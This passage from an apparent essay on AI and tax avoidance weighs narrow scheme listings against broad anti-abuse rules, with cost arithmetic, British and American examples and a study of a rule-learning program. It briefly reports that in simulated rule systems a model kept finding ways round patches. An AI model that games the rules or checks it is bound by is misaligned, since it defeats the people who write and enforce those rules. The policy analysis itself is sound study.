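Software maintainers had a similar problem in 2026, when AI found flaws faster than people could check the reports and write repairs. In both fields a search can run on thousands of computers at once, while each repair takes an expert's time and may create a new flaw. But a security researcher usually reports a flaw privately, and the software maker fixes it before publishing the details, whereas the Treasury has to publish a proposed listing, with a description of the scheme, long before it takes effect. Software makers also nearly always want the flaw gone, while some members of Congress may want to keep a loophole that benefits their supporters. The government's great advantage is that a court can cancel a tax saving years later and add a penalty, while a software company can't take back data that a thief has copied. A slow repair therefore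 does less lasting harm in tax, if the IRS finds the users in time.

### Narrow fixes or broad rules?

A narrow fix bans one scheme, so honest taxpayers know exactly what to avoid. American listings of tax schemes also cover "substantially similar" transactions, which makes them harder to sidestep. But if AI can produce a new variant every month, more than two dozen could appear in the time the Treasury takes to list one scheme. In the simulated rule systems described earlier, a model kept finding ways round patches that banned only the visible trick.

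Broad anti-avoidance rules, such as the American economic substance doctrine, apply to schemes that nobody has thought of yet. Britain has had a general anti-abuse rule since 2013, but it is deliberately hard to apply. HMRC must show that a scheme cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action, and it must first ask an independent panel for an opinion. This strict test protects ordinary tax planning, but it also leaves out schemes that are merely aggressive.

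Broad rules leave honest businesses uncertain about what they can do. A family company may have sound reasons to separate its property from its shops before selling the shops, and may also save tax by doing so. Its owners have to pay for advice on whether a court would object, or give up the plan.

Suppose a broad rule makes 50,000 honest businesses spend an extra $10,000 each on advice, or $500 million in all. Suppose it also stops 500 schemes that would each have cost the government $1 million. The government gains $500 million, the same amount the businesses spend, so the rule is hardly worth having. It may even do harm, because the recovered tax is only a transfer, while the advice uses up skilled work. If loopholes become cheap to find and the number of schemes rises to 2,500, the same rule brings in $2.5 billion, and honest businesses still spend $500 million. Making loopholes cheap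 to find therefore strengthens the case for broad rules, provided the tax agency has enough auditors to apply them.

The cost falls more heavily on small businesses. A $10,000 opinion uses up half the benefit of a reorganisation worth $20,000, but only 0.5% of a $2 million gain. AI might reduce this burden if it could reliably tell a small business that an ordinary transaction was safe, but predicting what a court will accept is one of its weakest skills.

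Fratrič and colleagues define the gain from a new restriction as the avoidance it blocks minus the legitimate activity it blocks. Their own program shows how hard it is to block only avoidance. It learned rules for recognising the most profitable plans, but about one in six of the plans it picked out was not among the most profitable. The researchers recommend restricting only the most serious cases and leaving the wording of the restrictions to people.

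A rule can also be broad without asking a judge to decide what the taxpayer intended. The 1986 limit on passive losses ended the doctors' partnerships by capping what investors could deduct, however a promoter had designed the deal. Some people with genuine losses had to wait to use them, although Congress let many smaller landlords keep deducting up to $25,000 a year. Similarly, a firm rule that nobody could deduct more than they actually stood to lose would have cut the $20 million BLIPS loss to about $1.4 million, the same amount as the fee. The rule would have worked even if officials had not known about BLIPS in advance, but Congress would have had to pass it.
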